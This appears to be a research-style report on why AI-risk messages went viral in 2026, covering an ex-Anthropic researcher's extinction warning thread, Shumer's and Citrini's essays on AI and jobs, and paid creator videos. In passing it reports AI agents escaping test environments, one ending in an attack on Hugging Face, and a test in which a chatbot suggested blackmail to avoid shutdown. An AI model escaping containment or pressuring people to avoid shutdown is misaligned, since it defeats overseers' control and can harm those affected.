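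The times for the first evening come from *Follow the Power* by amuse on X, a newsletter that opposes the regulation many of Coxon's supporters want. They match the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which reproduces many of the posts. Several people recorded the view counts at different times. Harding gave 86 million for Wednesday morning in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, and Forlini gave more than 150 million for Thursday afternoon in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). The last two figures come from copies of the post in Geudens's *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (2026) and Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026).

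The post got about half of its views in the first night and morning. It was already famous on X when politicians began to cite Coxon, about 15 hours after he posted. Company heads responded later still. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's essay within hours of its publication, and the next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The executives kept the argument in the news, but they had almost no part in the post's reach, which grew by only about 2 million views in the three days after the essay.

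These figures count views, which some of the coverage confused with people. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Wired report that the posts reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg writes of over 100 million accounts. The number of people is unknown but must be lower than the number of views, perhaps much lower for a post that users saw again each time someone quoted it.

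### Reposts, likes and replies

The line about killing everyone was in the third post. By 10 September that post had 24.1 million views, about a sixth as many as the first post, with 13,800 reposts and 119,000 likes. Most of the views on X were therefore of a message about "self-improving superintelligence" and reckless companies, with no mention of extinction or a date.

| Post | Views | Reposted | Liked | Reposts per 100 likes | Replies per 100 likes |
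|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's first post (15 September) | 169 million | 0.10% of views | 0.47% of views | 20.7 | 2.5 |
| Coxon's third post (10 September) | 24.1 million | 0.06% | 0.49% | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Hubinger's endorsement (10 September) | 40.2 million | 0.02% | 0.14% | 16.3 | 8.2 |
| Endorsement by Anna Wang of Anthropic (10 September) | 2.0 million | 0.20% | 1.10% | 18.1 | 3.8 |

None of Coxon's rates is remarkable. Sharma's resignation post got about 5,000 reposts from roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, a rate of 0.5 per cent, which is five times that of Coxon's first post. Sharma's smaller audience probably included more people who already followed AI safety, who repost more readily. Still, Coxon's post spread further because X's feed, large accounts and news reports put it in front of many more people, not because each viewer was unusually keen to repost it.

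Both of his posts also drew far more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, the limit in X's dormant "negativity" rule. If X had switched the rule on, the feed would have cut the posts' scores for everyone who didn't follow Coxon, which at the start was nearly everyone.

### What developers believe

The claim that AI developers hold these fears describes what they believe, and it is the best supported part of the thread. Hubinger replied that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that senior employees tend to be the most concerned (TheWrap, 2026). Wang, who had worked at Google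 DeepMind before Anthropic, called the fear common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

The confirmations don't support every part of Coxon's claim. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2030. Marks's "few years" is closer to Coxon's date, but Marks gave no probability. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Zeteo counts among the experts sounding the alarm, wrote that he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction. "The people building AI" is also too broad, since Coxon himself wrote in the next post that many at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes. Staff who disagreed with him had good reasons to keep quiet that week, so we can't tell from a list of those who agreed what share of the workforce they represent.

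Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024). The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. The average was between 15 and 20 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. The survey covered researchers across the field rather than employees of two companies, and its questions were not about 2030. It supports the claim that many AI researchers think such a disaster could happen, but provides little evidence about the deadline.

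The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. This need not contradict the survey, because a researcher can put the chance of eventual disaster at 5 per cent and still think no such disaster is close.

### The forecast and the missing evidence

The claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is a forecast, and it is hard to check because "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. Hubinger's estimate is more definite, but it gives only a lower limit, and ten safe years would not refute it.

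Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds his account of the labs disturbing and plausible. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities, so staff who call themselves "under 10%" or "over 10%" are guessing. The same objection applies to a confident claim that the chance is zero. Hubinger gave part of his reasoning. He considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves. His post that had 40 million views doesn't include this qualification.

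The thread contains few factual claims. Coxon did spend about three years at the two companies, but only about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, which a reader might take to mean that he had seen misconduct. However, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

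Forlini complained that the thread was vague and had no proof, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting". The complaint is fair to make about Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, which an outsider can't check without an incident, a document or a name. It is less fair to his report of what his colleagues believe, because the natural evidence for that is their own statements, and several of them made one. Forlini also wrote that Coxon offered no way forward. Coxon did mention agreements between labs and a temporary ban in his sixth post, but he explained neither.

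Retellings introduced clearer errors. One outlet dropped the "not" from Coxon's sentence about OpenAI and so reported that many people there *had* internalised the stakes. This made the company look knowingly reckless, when he had called it complacent. TheWrap quoted the sentence correctly. *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post*, on the blog of the software company MindStudio, has him claiming that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic understands the risks, although he wrote that the stakes at Anthropic "are well-understood". It also misnames him as Jacob Kaczynski.

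A subtler change was more common. In Forlini's headline, Coxon claims that AI could kill everyone by 2030, but he had written that the people building it believe it could. He shares the fear, so the headline doesn't misrepresent his views. But it replaces a claim that readers could check within hours, by reading his colleagues' replies, with one that nobody can check for years.

### Why this warning spread when earlier ones did not

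Noahpinion said it did not know why this resignation went "mega-viral" when so many like it had not. Coxon's being an insider does not easily explain the difference, because Leike was far more senior, and so was Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Still, an insider who gives up a well-paid job is more believable than a commentator, and Coxon reported what colleagues said in private as well as his own fears. He had also walked away from his Anthropic shares, but that cannot explain the post's first 100 million views, because it became public only on Wednesday, after the post had passed that number.

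paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, makes the best case for endorsement by colleagues. After earlier resignations, the people still in the building stayed silent. This time the head of alignment science agreed in public and attached a number, which turned one man's opinion into something like a disclosure. Once a few employees had spoken, others could do so at less risk to themselves. The timing fits, because Hubinger replied after only 83 minutes, and his post alone drew more than six times as many views as Leike's resignation.

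However, those views may be as much a result of the thread's fame as a cause of it. Hourly counts would help to separate the two. If the thread was spreading just as fast before 9.27 p.m. as after, the endorsement mattered less than paddo thinks. Not all the endorsers were independent current employees. Both paddo and Lichtenberg list Joe Benton among Anthropic's researchers, but he had left in late August and had once been on the same mathematics olympiad team as Coxon, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

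Coxon put his success down to timing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* quotes him pointing to recent cases of AI agents escaping from test environments, the best known of which ended in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini agrees that the attack gave people a concrete picture of AI going wrong. Lichtenberg also points to growing hostility to data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from shortly before the thread, 64 per cent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. When Hinton resigned, there was no such public mood to help a warning spread.

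This explains why September 2026 was a better moment than May 2023 or May 2024, but it doesn't explain everything. In July, also after an escape, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support a slower pace. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, yet Lichtenberg found that the letter had far less effect than the thread. One person who quits may make a better story than a list of names. People who dislike data centres because of their electricity bills may also have little interest in extinction.

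The available numbers give little support to the idea that hostile replies from famous accounts also helped the thread spread, although X's ranking formula gives as much weight to angry replies as to friendly ones. The political scientist Ian Bremmer mocked Coxon for reaching such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", but his reply came 26 hours after the thread appeared and had only about 20,000 views. Coxon's first post got 2.5 replies per 100 likes, which is low for a post that mainly provokes quarrels. Hubinger's got 8.2, so the number he attached may have been more contentious. These counts leave out quote-posts, which may have contained much of the hostility.

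Lichtenberg also considers that chance played a large part. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A small accident, such as which accounts see a post first, can start a cascade for a true claim as easily as for a false one. High share counts could help a cascade grow, since they made a threat look more serious in the experiments. On this account, Coxon's reach is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma, whose warning hardly spread.

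### Organised publicity

The thread's rapid spread first led people to suspect that someone had planned its success. According to amuse on X, Musk, who owns the site, could not remember another post from a new, barely used account spreading like this. That is odd but proves little, because X's feed sometimes shows posts from unknown accounts to many people.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had more evidence. He pointed out on a podcast that the Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, which means that someone had briefed the newspaper. The first three quote-posts came within 15 minutes, from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, all of whom campaign or publish on AI risk. Sacks argued that the message reached the public through an existing network of advocates. He also suggested that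 Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. *Follow the Power*, which otherwise sides with Sacks, concedes that the evidence for this is consistent with Coxon having had such a plan or not.

The newsletter also looks at funding. A fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. The newsletter acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. People with the same funder often know each other and hold similar views, which would be enough to explain why they quoted the same thread on the same evening.

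On 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". "Not at all," Coxon replied. He gave the Washington Post a narrower answer, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. He did say he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help amplify the post, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). In the Hindustan Times profile, he says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

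On 24 September, the technology and politics site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Pirate Wires cited two people with direct knowledge and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered its requests for comment.

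If the email and the two sources are right, a professional firm was helping with Coxon's publicity the day after the thread, and "not at all" was at best misleading. The narrower denial could still be true, because RedState dates the email to 9 September, after the post. The strongest hint of earlier planning is a claim that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, for interviews that would coincide with Coxon's announcement. RedState presents this as fact, but Pirate Wires attributes it to one source in its own summary on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted on a forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

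Nothing in the report indicates that the firm wrote the thread, paid Coxon or persuaded him to resign. Asianet Newsable notes that the report doesn't show his warnings were fabricated either. As paddo points out, people who leave a job with a message often brief a newspaper in advance. This kind of help can put someone on television within a day, and early quotes from well-followed accounts can give a post its first few hundred thousand views. But they probably can't account for 86 million views by the next morning, because organised campaigns on the same subject, including the July letter, had never come close.

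### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some sceptics suspect the companies rather than the advocates. Osterhout notes that some people called the thread a marketing ploy. A warning that a product could end humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, which might appeal to customers and investors, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had already written in the thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation because he had left two months before any of his shares vested.

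This answers the charge only in part, because he still holds shares in OpenAI, which would also benefit if talk of superhuman machines excited investors. But he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and floated a ban on improving its main product, which people trying to raise a share price don't usually do. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, insisted that he and his colleagues were truly scared and said he would give up all his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that Altman then said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Such a delay is expensive, but a company can have several reasons for it.

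*Follow the Power* makes a different charge, that large companies want rules that small rivals and makers of freely downloadable models could not meet. Amodei's essay does propose outside evaluators inside the labs and regulation to bind developers who won't join voluntarily. Lawmakers have good reason to ask who would profit from such rules. But even if both charges are correct, the employees may still believe what they wrote, because a sincere fear can also be good advertising or a convenient argument for regulation.

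### What the exposure changed

The thread changed what politicians talked about, at least for some weeks, but many of the proposals predated it. Five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders had announced legislation to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Cruz called the thread scary but said a pause was impossible because China would not stop. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of self-improving AI as his reasons for wanting a slower pace. The thread probably had more effect on when he and others spoke than on what they thought.

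The thread's effect on public opinion is harder to establish. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, eleven months before the thread, 53 per cent of respondents already gave a worried answer to a question about AI and the end of humanity. Politico, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos polled after the thread but asked different questions. More people will agree that a disaster is possible than that it is likely, and more will say they are "somewhat concerned" than that they expect it in their lifetime, so results can differ even if nobody has changed their mind.

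Even two polls with identical wording could miss a real effect. If one adult in ten saw the thread or heard about it in detail, and it persuaded a fifth of them to start worrying about extinction, the national figure would rise by 2 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each poll, a figure near 50 per cent would have to change by more than about 4.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. It would be better to question the same people in August and October and ask whether they had seen the thread.

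Experiments avoid the problem of wording because everyone answers the same questions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, an effect some critics of existential-risk warnings had feared. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction.

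The result makes it likely that some of Coxon's readers became more afraid of extinction, at least for a while. His thread could have had a stronger effect than a headline in a survey, because people saw it repeatedly, with a share count and with his former colleagues agreeing underneath. But many of them chose to read it because they were already worried, which would leave less room for their fear to grow.

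## Two essays on AI and jobs, February 2026

Seven months before Coxon resigned, two long essays about AI and white-collar jobs went viral. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February 2026, and it got more than 80 million views. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on 22 February. American share prices fell the next day, and many reporters blamed the essay.

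### A warning to friends and a memo from 2028

Shumer's company, OthersideAI, makes a writing assistant. He wrote the essay for his parents because he could find nothing about AI that was both accurate and easy to follow, according to TBPN's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026). Fortune ran a shortened version the next day, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). In it, he compares the present with February 2020, when few people took Covid seriously. He writes that AI already does the technical work of his job, and that he describes an app, leaves for four hours and comes back to find it finished.

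He then warns that law, finance, medicine and other fields will go the same way. He spends much of the rest advising readers to pay $20 a month for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day, build up savings and rethink what they tell their children about careers. In the last lines, he asks them to share the essay with someone they care about.

James van Geelen, who founded Citrini Research in 2023, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote the firm's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) for investors. Shah once worked as an analyst at Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. The essay takes the form of a memo dated 30 June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. It tells much of the story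 through invented headlines credited to real news outlets.

In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, and those workers spend less. Other companies then lose sales and buy more AI to cut costs. One imagined company cuts its yearly spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total spending falls from $105 million to $90 million, so it has no reason to stop buying AI when sales are weak. Later, software companies default on their loans and well-paid professionals struggle with their mortgages. The authors end the fiction by reminding readers that it is still February 2026, and they urge investors to check their portfolios.

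### Views and likes

Shumer's essay got more than 55 million views in about 24 hours (Fortune's *The flawed assumptions behind Matt Shumer's viral X post*) and had 73 million by Thursday morning (QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You*, 2026). The count later reached 82 million (AI with Alec's *AIWA "The One Thing" #06*), so about two-thirds of the views came in the first day. Few viewers pressed "like". When Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* went online, the essay had 33 million views and 53,000 likes, a rate of 0.16 per cent, about a third of the rate for Coxon's first post.

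Ghoshal reported in Livemint that Citrini's text had about 8.2 million views, 12,000 likes and 8,000 reposts on 24 February. ArchUp's *June 2028* later put the views at more than 23 million. If Ghoshal's rounded figures are right, the text had about 67 reposts for every 100 likes, more than three times the ratio for Coxon's first post. People may have reposted it to warn or inform others without endorsing the forecast.

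Neither total shows how many people read the essays, which are about 5,000 and 7,000 words long. The totals also leave out people who read Shumer's essay in Fortune or Citrini's on Substack, where Citrini already had a large following.

### Why they may have spread

| Feature | Shumer | Citrini | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | Job losses | Job losses and a crash | Moderate: people shared negative news articles more |
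| Threat to the reader | "you're next" | Mainly a threat to the economy | Weak: in the experiment on AI and jobs, the broader threat seemed more relevant to readers |
| Insider's voice and personal stake | "it happened to me first" | Anecdotes about friends and clients | A guess |
| Near date | One to five years | June 2028 | A guess |
| Story set in the future | No | Yes | A guess |
| Plain language | Yes | Partly, with much financial jargon | A guess |
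| Request to share | Yes | No | A guess |

People have made reasonable guesses about why these texts spread, but mostly after seeing them succeed. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought Shumer's essay worked because it was "digestible", unlike Amodei's. Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, wrote that the essay had a whistle-blower's tone and that her chest tightened as she read it. Her reaction is evidence that the essay could frighten someone, but not that frightened readers shared it. The same features may be just as common in AI essays that hardly anyone read.

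Shumer's request to share the essay may have raised it in X's ranking. If the ranking already gave copied links and direct messages more weight than likes in February, as it did in August, readers who sent the essay to a parent or friend could have helped it more than those who liked it. But nobody outside X knows how many readers sent it.

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) copied Citrini's memo-from-the-future format and even its date line, but put unemployment at 3.1 per cent. Comparing how often viewers shared each text would hold the format constant while varying the message. It still wouldn't be a clean test, since Citrini's memo came first and Citrini had its own audience.

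### Shumer's claims, ten months later

Shumer offered no data for his claim that AI finishes complex apps with no corrections needed. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype" and complained that it left out a crucial detail, that a well-known test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, only requires models to succeed half the time. The score is the length of the software tasks a model completes at that rate, measured in human working time, so a model that scores five hours fails about half of the tasks that take a person five hours. Marcus was right about the score, and he agreed with Shumer that the newest systems could be left to work alone more than before.

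Later evidence has supported Shumer on the direction of change. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described using Claude to move about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. That is a far larger job than a four-hour app, although one engineer still had to supervise.

According to Velikov's summary in *Something Big Is Happening*, the longer version of the essay also said that progress was speeding up and that AI had begun to help build its successors. These claims have held up well for at least one company. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI's help with research.

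Shumer was less careful in reporting Amodei's prediction. He wrote that Amodei had said AI "will eliminate" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but Amodei had told Axios in May 2025 only that it could. Five years from that interview is 2030.

So far, the job losses that employers blame on AI are small compared with the labour market. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total equals 0.13 per cent of American jobs. Goldman does see AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. HRD America reports that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, though hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000.

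The layoff count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because they may avoid mentioning AI. Ghoshal noted that Amazon spoke of removing bureaucracy when it cut thousands of corporate jobs, although its chief executive had said earlier that AI would shrink the workforce. The count also leaves out graduates who were never hired, which matters most for a claim about entry-level jobs.

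Shumer wrote that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026 and would then take time to affect the economy, so low unemployment doesn't refute his claim. But most readers who took "you're next" to mean 2026 would have been wrong.

### Citrini's scenario against the data

Citrini's scenario begins in 2026, so jobs data can already test its early part. In the memo, American employers have fewer than 5.5 million job openings in October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each one. This implies some 9.4 million unemployed, or about 5.5 per cent of the labour force. The actual rate in November was 4.0 per cent, or about 6.8 million people, well below what the memo implies for October. However, the memo puts the worst job losses in 2027 and 10.2 per cent unemployment in 2028, which can't be tested yet.

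The memo also describes vacancies in software, finance and consulting collapsing at the end of 2026 while construction stays stable. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which fits the memo's account of construction. Its figures only partly fit the collapse in the other three sectors, because the damage Goldman finds is limited to certain kinds of work.

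Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the best-known rebuttal four days after the memo. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm pointed to an 11 per cent rise in job postings for software engineers over a year and to stable daily use of AI at work. These figures are good evidence against a collapse in early 2026, but little evidence about the collapse in vacancies that the memo placed nine months later.

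Citadel's economic argument is stronger than Citrini's. Suppose AI saves companies $100 in wages, of which the workers would have spent $90. If owners and customers spend $90 of the savings, through investment, dividends or lower prices, total demand stays the same. If they spend only $60, demand falls by $30. Citadel argued that Citrini's outcome requires labour income to collapse and owners to spend none of their gains. Demand would fall somewhat if owners and customers spent even a little less than the workers would have, but a crash on Citrini's scale would require them to spend far less. Citadel also argued that rapid automation would drive up the price of computing until human workers were cheaper for some tasks.

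In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman also thought the economics of Citrini's memo was wrong. In his view, AI could cause a recession only if the people and companies it hurt were deep in debt and had to cut their spending sharply, and he saw no evidence of that. The memo does describe such debts, in loans to software companies and in mortgages, so the dispute is about whether they are large and fragile enough to cause a recession. Krugman also wrote, incorrectly, that the memo didn't emphasize AI's ability to replace workers, when white-collar layoffs drive its whole scenario.

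The memo has partial support. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, pointed to the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose but wages stagnated. This supports the claim that workers may miss out on the gains, but not the claim that the economy would crash. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a similar spiral and finds that the spiral can produce a crisis, but that large, fast government payments to households could fully offset the lost demand. Unlike the memo, the paper lists results that would count against it if they occurred by 2028, such as wages in AI-exposed occupations growing at least as fast as the average.

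### What happened to "a scenario, not a prediction"

Citrini called its essay "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. Most news coverage kept this label somewhere, but often left it out of the headline or contradicted it with a verb in the next sentence.

| Outlet | What it did with the label |
|---|---|
| Invezz | Kept it in the headline, as a "thought exercise" |
| Asia Business Daily | Lost it in the headline, which said the S&P 500 "May Drop 38% in Two Years", and restored it in the article |
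| Entrepreneur | "Viral Doomsday AI Report" in the headline, "hypothetical scenario" just below |
| Livemint | Quoted it, but also wrote of a paper "predicting job losses" |
| Oninvest | Replaced it with a report "claiming" that unemployment could reach 10 per cent |

The articles are Invezz's *Citrini's 'thought exercise' on AI sparks selloff in Visa, DoorDash, others*, Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years*, Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026), Ghoshal's report and Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). They are examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often the label was lost. Social media posts may have lost it more often, since a screenshot of one invented Bloomberg headline would leave out the preface and the year it was written.

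Citrini itself also blurred the line. In the closing paragraphs, it says it is certain that AI will keep accelerating and that the premium on human intelligence "will narrow". Those are predictions, so the label covers only the crash, the dates and the numbers.

People then turned the scenario into a bet. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes a prediction market that pays out if at least three of five conditions, such as unemployment above 10 per cent, are met before July 2028.

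### Did the memo move the market?

On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7 per cent. Several companies named in the memo fell much further. American Express closed down 7.2 per cent, Capital One 8.8 per cent and the investment firm KKR 8.9 per cent, according to *Stock Market Update* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was the first market dip caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction".

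But investors had other reasons to sell. President Trump had just raised a global tariff from 10 to 15 per cent, and CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) put the tariff first and didn't mention Citrini. IBM fell 13.1 per cent after news that Claude could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still use. KKR and similar firms were already under pressure because a rival, Blue Owl Capital, had restricted withdrawals. Small wrote that many stocks named in the memo had fallen sharply, and listed Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM, but the memo mentions none of them.

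The timing leaves it unclear whether the memo caused Monday's fall. The memo had been public since Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before it fell, as Sosnick (2026) noted for Interactive Brokers. If most traders had already read the memo, this suggests it wasn't the cause, but its audience was still growing. The index had fallen further, by 1.6 per cent, during an AI scare on 12 February, according to Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026). That was before Citrini published the memo but two days after Shumer published his essay, so anyone looking for a viral text to blame could have chosen Shumer's.

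The fall in card companies' shares is the best evidence that the memo had an effect. The memo named American Express and argued that unemployed professionals would spend less on their cards, whereas a tool for COBOL programs does not obviously threaten the company. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) linked American Express's fall to research warning of mass unemployment. *Stock Market Update* attributed the fall to fears that AI would slow spending by people on high incomes. This is Citrini's argument, although the update doesn't name Citrini.

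An event study could narrow this down. If American Express shares usually move 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the S&P 500, the general fall would explain 1.2 points of the 7.2, leaving 6 to explain. Researchers could calculate the same remainder for similar companies that the memo didn't name, matched on exposure to AI. The matching is necessary because Citrini picked companies that AI seemed likely to hurt, and such shares may fall on any AI news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes that shares react unevenly in this way to announcements about what AI can do. Comparing share prices with mentions of the memo minute by minute would also help.

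### The charges against Shumer, and who saw the rebuttals

Many critics attacked Shumer's motives. Tim Rice of the Daily Wire mocked him for selling AI tools while telling people that AI tools are their only way out. Shumer does have a stake, since he runs an AI company and has invested in several others. The version in Fortune recommends Claude and ChatGPT rather than his own product, though it also invites readers to follow him on X. Marcus recalled that others had failed to replicate Shumer's claims for an earlier model. These are good reasons to want evidence for what Shumer says about his own work, but they have no bearing on METR's measurements or on what Amodei said.

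Others dismissed the essay as "AI-generated word salad". Shumer said he had used Claude for ideas, criticism and wording, but had written the first draft himself. Megan McArdle of the Washington Post replied to the critics that if such a text could convince so many people, that was evidence AI would be disruptive. Her point about persuasion is fair, but a persuasive essay is little evidence of whether AI can do a lawyer's job.

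In interviews, Shumer was more cautious than in the essay, which had ended with a section called "What I know". He said that people deserved time to prepare even if the chance was only 20 per cent, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. He told TBPN that it would be years before AI argued cases in court, and that law partners might thrive while junior lawyers suffered.

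The rebuttals don't seem to have published view counts, so we can't reliably tell how many of the original readers saw one. Some had large platforms. Fortune, which had run Shumer's essay, also ran a reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, in which Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could do complex tasks at record speed but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Critics who quoted the essay on X to attack it may have widened its audience, if the feed already rewarded hostile quotes then, as it did in August.

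## Creators paid to warn or reassure people about AI

Organisations can reach more people with a message about AI by paying other creators to carry it. The videos on the YouTube channel of the British campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid to make with another creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

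The gap is weak evidence that ControlAI's message appeals to people, because popular creators bring their own viewers. A fairer test would compare the sponsored SciShow episode with the channel's other episodes.

### Recruiting creators

Groups that warn about AI have also begun to train creators. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of their content in that time to deal with AI's effects on society. Content about automation at work counts, as does content about catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

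Paid creators don't necessarily share their sponsor's fears. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted to show viewers a variety of opinions.

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the fellows that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. In the experiment, a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz took "murder" from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but people who saw only the title could not tell that the events happened in a test.

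Spartz's story is a before-and-after comparison, and YouTube might have begun to recommend the video anyway. In one of Upworthy's randomised tests, the best of four headlines drew less than twice as many clicks as the worst. A title may matter more on YouTube, where extra clicks can lead the site to recommend a video to more people, but one success isn't enough to tell how much.

### The AI 2027 film

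The most successful of these films came from AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The film retells *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems rapidly overtake humans and may destroy them. The makers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 8.9 million by late December 2025 and has since passed 10 million.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, put its cost at $126,000, with about $51,000 in direct spending and $75,000 in staff time. The makers later gave a total of about $160,000. Their figure for direct spending was almost the same, but they assigned a higher value to some 450 hours of staff time.

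Their second film, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

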